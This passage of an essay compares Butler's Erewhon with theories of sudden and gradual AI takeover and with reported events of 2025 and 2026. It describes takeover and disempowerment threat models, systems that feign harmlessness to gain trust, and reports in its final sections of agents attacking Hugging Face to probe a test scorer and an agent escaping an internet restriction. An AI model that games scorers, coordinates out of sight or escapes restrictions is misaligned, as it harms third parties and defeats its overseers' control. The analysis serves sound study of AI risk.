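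Butler's account does contain one feedback loop, though he doesn't call it that. Machines feed more people, who can then invent and tend more machines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites a study of the last million years which found that growth sped up roughly in proportion to population size. But this loop is slow, because people take about twenty years to grow up. Ord calls the time one cycle of such a loop takes its generation time. For some changes to AI software it may be only seconds, and for training a new model it is months.

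Generation time also explains why nothing will reach infinity at year 10. The formula assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, but a real system has to finish one round of work before its successor can begin the next. Ord proves that growth can become infinite only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks very unlikely. Suppose the system with falling resistance could improve itself only once a year. Its capability would be about 6 in year 10, 20 in year 12, 400 in year 14 and 26 million in year 16. The explosion would still happen a few years later, so people would be little safer.

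The growth must eventually reach a limit, such as the best that chips or algorithms can do, but that limit may be far above human ability. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If machines made it only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress.

The table also shows that an explosion would be hard to predict. After five years the three systems are at 1.5, 1.6 and 2, and nobody can measure machine intelligence precisely enough to be sure which path a real system is on. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula.

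The three paths differ most in how much advantage a lead gives. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. With steady human effort, the leader is less than 1 per cent ahead by year 50. With constant resistance, it is always about 5 per cent ahead. With falling resistance, it is 10 per cent ahead after five years, twice as capable after nine and a half, and six times as capable five weeks before the formula breaks down. So Bostrom's decisive advantage depends heavily on falling resistance or very steep exponential growth. A system that doubled its capability every month would be 64 times as capable as a rival six months behind.

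### Six points of comparison

| | Butler | Sudden takeover | Turing's lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Owners and makers keep choosing more useful machines | Machines improve their own successors | Machines learn from teachers, then from one another |
| How long it takes | Ten thousand years or more | From hours to a few years after machines match people | "Not long" to surpass people, and control "at some stage" |
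| Whether one agent plans it | Nobody plans it | A superintelligence does | Turing mentions no plan |
| Whether there is a fight | Machines fight only each other, through their owners | The machine strikes when it is sure to win | Turing mentions no fight |
| Whether people consent | Most do, for better food and clothing | Nobody asks them | Many object at first, and Turing doesn't say what they do later |
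| What could stop it | Everyone giving up advanced machines together | Not building it, or giving it the right aims beforehand | Turing suggests nothing |

Sudden takeover requires a machine that plans, and this matters most for what counts as evidence. For Yudkowsky and Soares, it is crucial whether AI systems have aims of their own and whether they hide them. These questions hardly matter to Butler's treatise writer, whose machines rule because people who neglect them lose money. If engineers learned to build machines that wanted nothing, they would remove the danger Bostrom describes, but the owners in Butler's account would still buy better engines.

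Neither Butler's account nor Bostrom's includes the long war between people and robots familiar from films. In Butler's account, people have no reason to fight because they are better off, while a machine in Bostrom's that expected a long war would wait until it could avoid one.

The table simplifies the question of consent. Nobody would agree to be overthrown by a superintelligence, but companies and governments would choose to build it, and each could say that a rival would build it otherwise. Accounts of sudden takeover therefore begin with the competition that Butler describes. They differ from his account once the machine becomes better than its makers at improving machines, because the makers' choices then matter less and less.

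The accounts also differ about why people would fail to stop the takeover. Butler's people have thousands of years to stop it but little wish to. People facing a sudden takeover would badly want to stop it, but might learn of the danger only when it was too late. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international halt before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom focused more on giving a machine the right aims before it takes off.

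Turing is closer to Good than to Butler on pace and on cleverness as the source of power. But the machines in his lecture do not design their successors, although in 1950 he had expected machines to help write their own programmes. Bostrom's takeover also typically begins with one system that has surpassed all the others, whereas Turing's machines need to converse with each other.

### Many systems instead of one

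The oldest objection to sudden takeover is that no single system would get so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers this dispute at length; "foom" is slang for a machine's sudden leap in ability. Robin Hanson, an economist, held that progress comes from many small improvements across an economy, whose members trade with and copy one another. Even the industrial revolution did not let one factory take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to rewrite its own mind would not need to trade for improvements, and that humans had surpassed the other apes without trading with them.

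Boudry and Friederich's point that companies borrow from their competitors supports Hanson. A rival half a year behind can catch up faster if it can copy what the leader has done. But copying also takes time, and if progress speeds up while copying does not, the same delay leaves the rival further behind. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if growth is steady but much weaker if growth is explosive, which is what it is meant to disprove.

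*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the picture of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence. It argues that every earlier intelligence explosion in human history was social and expects the next to be social too. This fits well with Turing's picture of machines that converse with each other. The argument has some force as an objection to the idea of one all-powerful planner, but a society of machines could also improve quickly, and people might have no more say in it than horses had in the industrial revolution. The machines might also be copies of one model and tend to act alike, and then they would differ little from a single system.

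### The dispute in late 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent case that such an explosion is possible. The twenty-two researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

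The paper's first sentence says that computer scientists have long expected AI systems to design ever-better successors, and cites Good's article and Turing's 1951 lecture. Good did say this, but the machines in Turing's lecture learn but do not design successors.

Chan and colleagues start by estimating the size of an AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. The estimate assumes a system as good as a human expert that costs no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies now employ a few thousand researchers.

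Adding researchers may not speed up progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues weigh added effort against rising difficulty using r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each gain in software then adds more research effort than the next gain requires, and fades if r is below 1. Central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and the plausible range for two of the fields includes values below 1.

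On the central estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about three-quarters as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress after about 17 months would be ten times as fast as it is now. This growth would fall between the two kinds of self-improvement in the illustration.

The estimates of r come from years in which computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, which would make the true r higher. Chan and colleagues mention both problems and don't claim to know which is larger.

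They discuss other bottlenecks too, and their evidence for overcoming these is thinner:

- **Computing power.** Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether they must.
- **Data.** The supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 even for the present rate of progress. Systems can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which has worked in mathematics and programming. In biology, somebody has to run the experiment.
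- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do might hold up all the rest. A theoretical model suggests that fast enough automation could still produce an explosion, but there are no good data on which jobs these would be.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from the beginning, but it is unclear how far that can go.

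The last of these is Ord's generation time in practice. If training runs stay at three months, a system completes its main loop of self-improvement only four times a year, however clever it is. That would rule out Vinge's day or two, unless the system found a quicker way to improve itself, but not a transformation within a few years.

Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes ordinary research as a process whose own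 efficiency stays fixed, so that further progress takes more and more human effort. This resembles Butler's case, but with rising resistance as well. The paper says that the value of systems that improve the research process itself "remains unclear" for the most advanced AI research.

Several industry leaders were less cautious and said in August that the singularity had arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. For Vinge, there was no singularity without superhuman intelligence. Computers have helped to design better computer chips for decades, so by the looser definition the singularity arguably began long ago.

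Opinion has also moved among people who expected a slower change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is not a complete reversal, because even a gradual takeoff, as the term is used in this debate, is much faster than the change described in *Erewhon*. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

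Even an explosion of research would not by itself put machines in control. Chan and colleagues say that laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow its effects on the rest of the world, and that AI could also speed up safety research. They list loss of control as one of three dangers. The second is that threats such as engineered viruses would develop faster than society could adapt, since a virus spreads by itself but a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. The third is that a company or state would turn a modest lead into a decisive one. This is Bostrom's strategic advantage, but here people might hold it and use it against other people.

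Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how much AI research is already done by machines, by requiring reports and perhaps placing auditors inside the companies. They also suggest limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular work in data centres. Such a speed limit would address the treatise writer's main worry better than the Erewhonians' 271-year rule did. It would face the same difficulty with rivals, since a country that slowed down alone would let another take the lead. They therefore also want governments to prepare ways of checking that other countries are keeping to an agreed pace.

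## Gradual loss of control in recent writing and in the events of 2025 and 2026

Some recent writers think people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion or any decisive moment. In their accounts, machines gain power much as Butler's do, by being useful, and owners who limit their use of machines lose business to owners who don't. They think this could take years or decades, whereas the contented Erewhonians allowed ten thousand years.

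### Christiano and Critch

Two of these accounts are older than the chatbots that made AI widely discussed. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A machine can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, since anyone can count the votes. Learning to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her is much harder.

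Christiano thought machine learning would widen this gap. Companies that pursue measured profit would manipulate their customers and capture their regulators, and police forces that aim for fewer complaints would suppress complaints. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to correct without machines, which would also be pursuing easily measured targets. The mine owners in the earlier illustration had a similar problem, since they chose pumps for their usefulness and also became dependent on them.

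He expected some populist demands for reform, but perhaps no point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The treatise writer likewise says that an owner who neglects his machines will fall behind.

In the second half of the essay, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They would behave well at first, because people would trust them with more if they were useful and looked harmless. Butler's phrase "serve that they may rule" describes them better than it describes looms, which have no such purpose. People would come to rely on these systems too heavily to recover if many failed at once, and a war or natural disaster might set off that failure. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders finding that their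 automated forces ignore an order. Christiano thought it might be very expensive to reduce this dependence in advance. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they would have no other options.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) describes a loss of control in which the AI systems don't scheme. In its main story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they replace almost all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.

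People are pleased at first, because goods become very cheap. Low prices also protect the companies in court, since courts in competition cases mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and nobody can stop them. The companies go on producing until they have used up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

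Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and it ends the same way each time. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whoever carries out each step. He argued that correcting or shutting down a single company would not be enough because competition between companies would remain, as it would among the treatise writer's mill owners.

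Christiano objected that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also be fully automated and produce as efficiently as any other. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. Later critics of the gradual accounts have mostly repeated this question.

### Why institutions have looked after people

The fullest of these accounts is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever tries to seize power.

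Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have. They think laws and elections are part of the reason, but that these systems also stayed in line with human interests because they needed people to take part. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and officials, so a company or state that treated people too badly harmed itself. If machines can do the same work better and more cheaply, this protection disappears, even if no law is repealed.

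The state is the clearest case. A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments that live on oil or other resources have less reason, and Kulveit and colleagues use such "rentier" states as a precedent. Suppose that a quarter of a country's workers stop work, so that the government loses a quarter of what it collects from taxes on work. (The figures are invented.)

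| Share of revenue that comes from taxes on work | Share of all revenue lost in the strike |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.5% |

No government can ignore losing a fifth of its income, but it might endure losing a fortieth. The strikers in the last row are just as angry and may be just as numerous, but they have much less bargaining power.

According to the argument about culture, ideas compete for followers, and in the past ruinous ideas tended to disappear because the groups that adopted them became poorer or died out. If machines do the work, a group could believe something disastrous for its members and still prosper economically. AI systems would also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and some would learn to exploit human weaknesses.

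Kulveit and colleagues think that each kind of decline would make the others worse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of those profits on influencing the state and public opinion. Anyone who resisted would eventually lose their place to someone who didn't. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process. They think it could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

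### The reversal of Butler's argument

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay, which they read as a case against sudden disempowerment, although its second half describes one. There is no good evidence that these writers drew on Butler. Christiano does not mention him, and says that none of his concerns is new. Critch names the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 had imagined an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people. Critch certainly knew of Butler by 2023, when he and Russell listed Butler's 1863 letter in *TASRA*, but that was two years after his own story about such companies. The executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't mention Butler either. Anyone who thinks about competition and useful machines could arrive at much the same forecast.

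The contented Erewhonians expected kind treatment because the machines would need people to make, feed and repair them. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think this need will disappear, which is when the danger they describe begins.

The treatise writer sees the stoker as a slave who cooks for his engine, while Kulveit and colleagues would see him as a man with some power left, because the engine stops if he goes home. A country where everybody tends machines would horrify the treatise writer, but Kulveit and colleagues would worry more about one where nobody needs to and everybody lives on an allowance.

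Being needed is a weaker protection than their argument suggests. Cotton planters in the American South needed their slaves and fed them, but that didn't make the slaves free. People gain from being needed mainly when they can refuse to work. Yet many countries treat pensioners fairly well although few pensioners work. Pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old.

Butler's letter compares people to horses and dogs. Horses became much rarer when they lost their work, but dogs are still numerous because people are fond of them, even though most no longer herd or guard. So a group that loses its usefulness can avoid disaster if those in charge care about it for some other reason. The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could build AI that cares about them in this way.

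### Objections and replies

One critic argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose their wages but keep their property, so the income from machines would go to the people who owned them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, companies could copy them so quickly that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them. Failing that, governments could tax them. The critic agreed that most people might lose nearly all their influence, but thought that the owners and rulers would keep theirs. On this view, the dangers are that a few people will have too much power or that the AI will disobey its owners, and gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger.

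Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and that people can own something in name without controlling it. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in setting the duties and spending the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he has no real say in either. A defender of the account added that a worker who loses his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

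The example of the king shows that a title can survive long after the power has gone. But another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power imperceptibly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and their successors gave up the rest of their power partly because they remembered this. If the comparison holds, people may keep the titles to their property but lose control of it, and there could be a fight before they do.

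Other critics argue that self-interest would be enough to prevent the loss of control. If AI systems honestly do what their users want, a president or chief executive could ask one whether a new arrangement would leave him without power, and refuse if the answer is yes. There are only a few leading countries and companies, so their heads could make an agreement, perhaps with AI's help. A comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* names the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger among those who think the problem is real but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter agrees with them, but admits that "not existential" is true only in a technical sense, since it would also be true if one billionaire ruled the earth and killed nearly everyone else.

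A defender of the account answered with a simple model in which two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and the team with more power at the end survives. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives its AI the same goal but requires that the team's people stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge. Both teams' AIs do exactly what they are told, so better obedience would not change the result.

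The model assumes that human control weakens a team and that the weaker team does not survive. If two teams start out equally powerful, and one grows by 2 per cent a week while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 1.5 per cent, the careful team will be about 22 per cent weaker after a year. That could be fatal in a war, but in most industries a company that much smaller than its rival stays in business. Reducing competitive pressure, as Critch suggests, would therefore help even if nobody improved the AI.

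The critic also argued that a gradual danger needs less attention now than a sudden one, because people have time to understand it and respond. The best answer is still the treatise writer's point that the longer people wait, the more they lose by stopping.

The same critic made the best case he could for the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, people who hand the most over to AI do best, so they adopt opinions that justify doing so. They say that a machine's preferences are as good as anyone's, or that they don't care what happens in twenty years. Most of them choose AI systems that play down the risk. People who want the truth invest in AI less eagerly, so their share of everything shrinks. The first group is much like the contented Erewhonians.

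### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account together with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He thinks both describe people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Both include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using profits to change the law, but none that slows the process. He says that people have historically argued about new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course.

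Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to a door that somebody has to open and that people can then decide whether to walk through. He also uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. In the same way, he argues, people may react to what they expect AI to do before it does it. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by its arrival.

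Butler's Erewhonians fought a civil war over a professor's forecast about machines, before any machine had harmed them. Recent accounts of gradual loss of control repeat the professor's forecast but mostly leave out what his readers did about it.

Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and act together. They answer that the state and culture, which people would use to resist, would be weakening at the same time. In Critch's third version, too, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments decline because doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. But Jedlička is right that none of this rules out a serious fight, and one might come early, while people still had the means to win it.

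### How far people already rely on AI

The events of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about the steps in Butler's argument, starting with reliance. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In about fifteen months, the company handed most of an expert job to a machine without being forced to, presumably because it found the machine useful, as Butler would expect.

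The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the machine. It shows who wrote the code, but not who decided what the code should do, who checked it afterwards, or how much the company depends on the machine. Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all of the code themselves not long ago, and could probably do so again, though much more slowly. In ten years they may no longer be able to.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. Nearly four firms in five still didn't use it, and most of those would presumably carry on if it disappeared. The survey measures only how many firms use AI, not how much they depend on it.

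The share of firms using AI is rising by half a percentage point a month. At that rate, every firm would be using it in about thirteen years. New technologies rarely spread steadily, and some firms will never want AI. But even if the spread took ten times as long, it would be much too fast for Butler's "imperceptible approaches", because the people who started it would live to see a good part of it.

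### Anthropic's promise to pause

A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more direct evidence about competition. The policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities in its models, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

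Anthropic's position is close to that of the mill owner who worries about engines and buys the better one anyway. It had considered in advance when it ought to stop, and then made stopping depend on what its rivals were doing. Weakening a safety promise does little for a company's reputation, so Anthropic's reason for doing it deserves some weight.

But competition is also a convenient reason, since Anthropic makes more money if it doesn't pause. The change doesn't show that a pause would have ruined the company, which could have kept the pledge and accepted a smaller share of the market. The treatise writer would say that companies willing to do this disappear, but one company's policy is not enough to prove him right.

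### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 counts against the contented Erewhonians' forecast that people and machines would never clash openly. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

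These agents attacked a company that had no part in setting the test, and no person had told them to. Butler's machines fight through their human owners, who do the planning, so his treatise writer has no explanation for an attack like this.

The attack doesn't fit the standard account of sudden takeover well either. The agents were not hiding their intentions until they were strong enough to win, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days. The agents seem to have wanted to understand their score better, not to gain power over anyone. This is closer to the first half of Christiano's essay, where machines pursue whatever people measure. He might also have called it a warning shot, and he feared that people would not respond to the danger until they had seen a clear one.

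The agents talked to each other, as Turing expected machines to do, but the result hardly counts as control. The attack took place during a hacking test, so it is poor evidence of how such agents behave when answering letters or running a warehouse.

### The pauses of August and September

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

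According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference is the ordinary running of a model). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

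These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of Butler's argument, in which people are already too dependent on machines to stop anything. Two of the leading companies stopped valuable work while competing with each other, and no law required them to. OpenAI did so within weeks of an attack by its own agents, and Anthropic did so only six months after dropping its pledge.

But the August pauses stopped work only on future models, and customers kept using the existing ones. The Erewhonians banned new inventions and also destroyed old machines, which is harder. A company that halts a training run loses time and money, but its customers can keep working. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, too little time for a rival to gain much, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while others carried on.

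The treatise writer would have asked the harder question of whether people could switch off the AI they already use and bear the consequences. Most American firms probably could have done so in 2026, because they weren't using AI. Anthropic would have to go back to having people write its code, and no company has yet tried a change like that.
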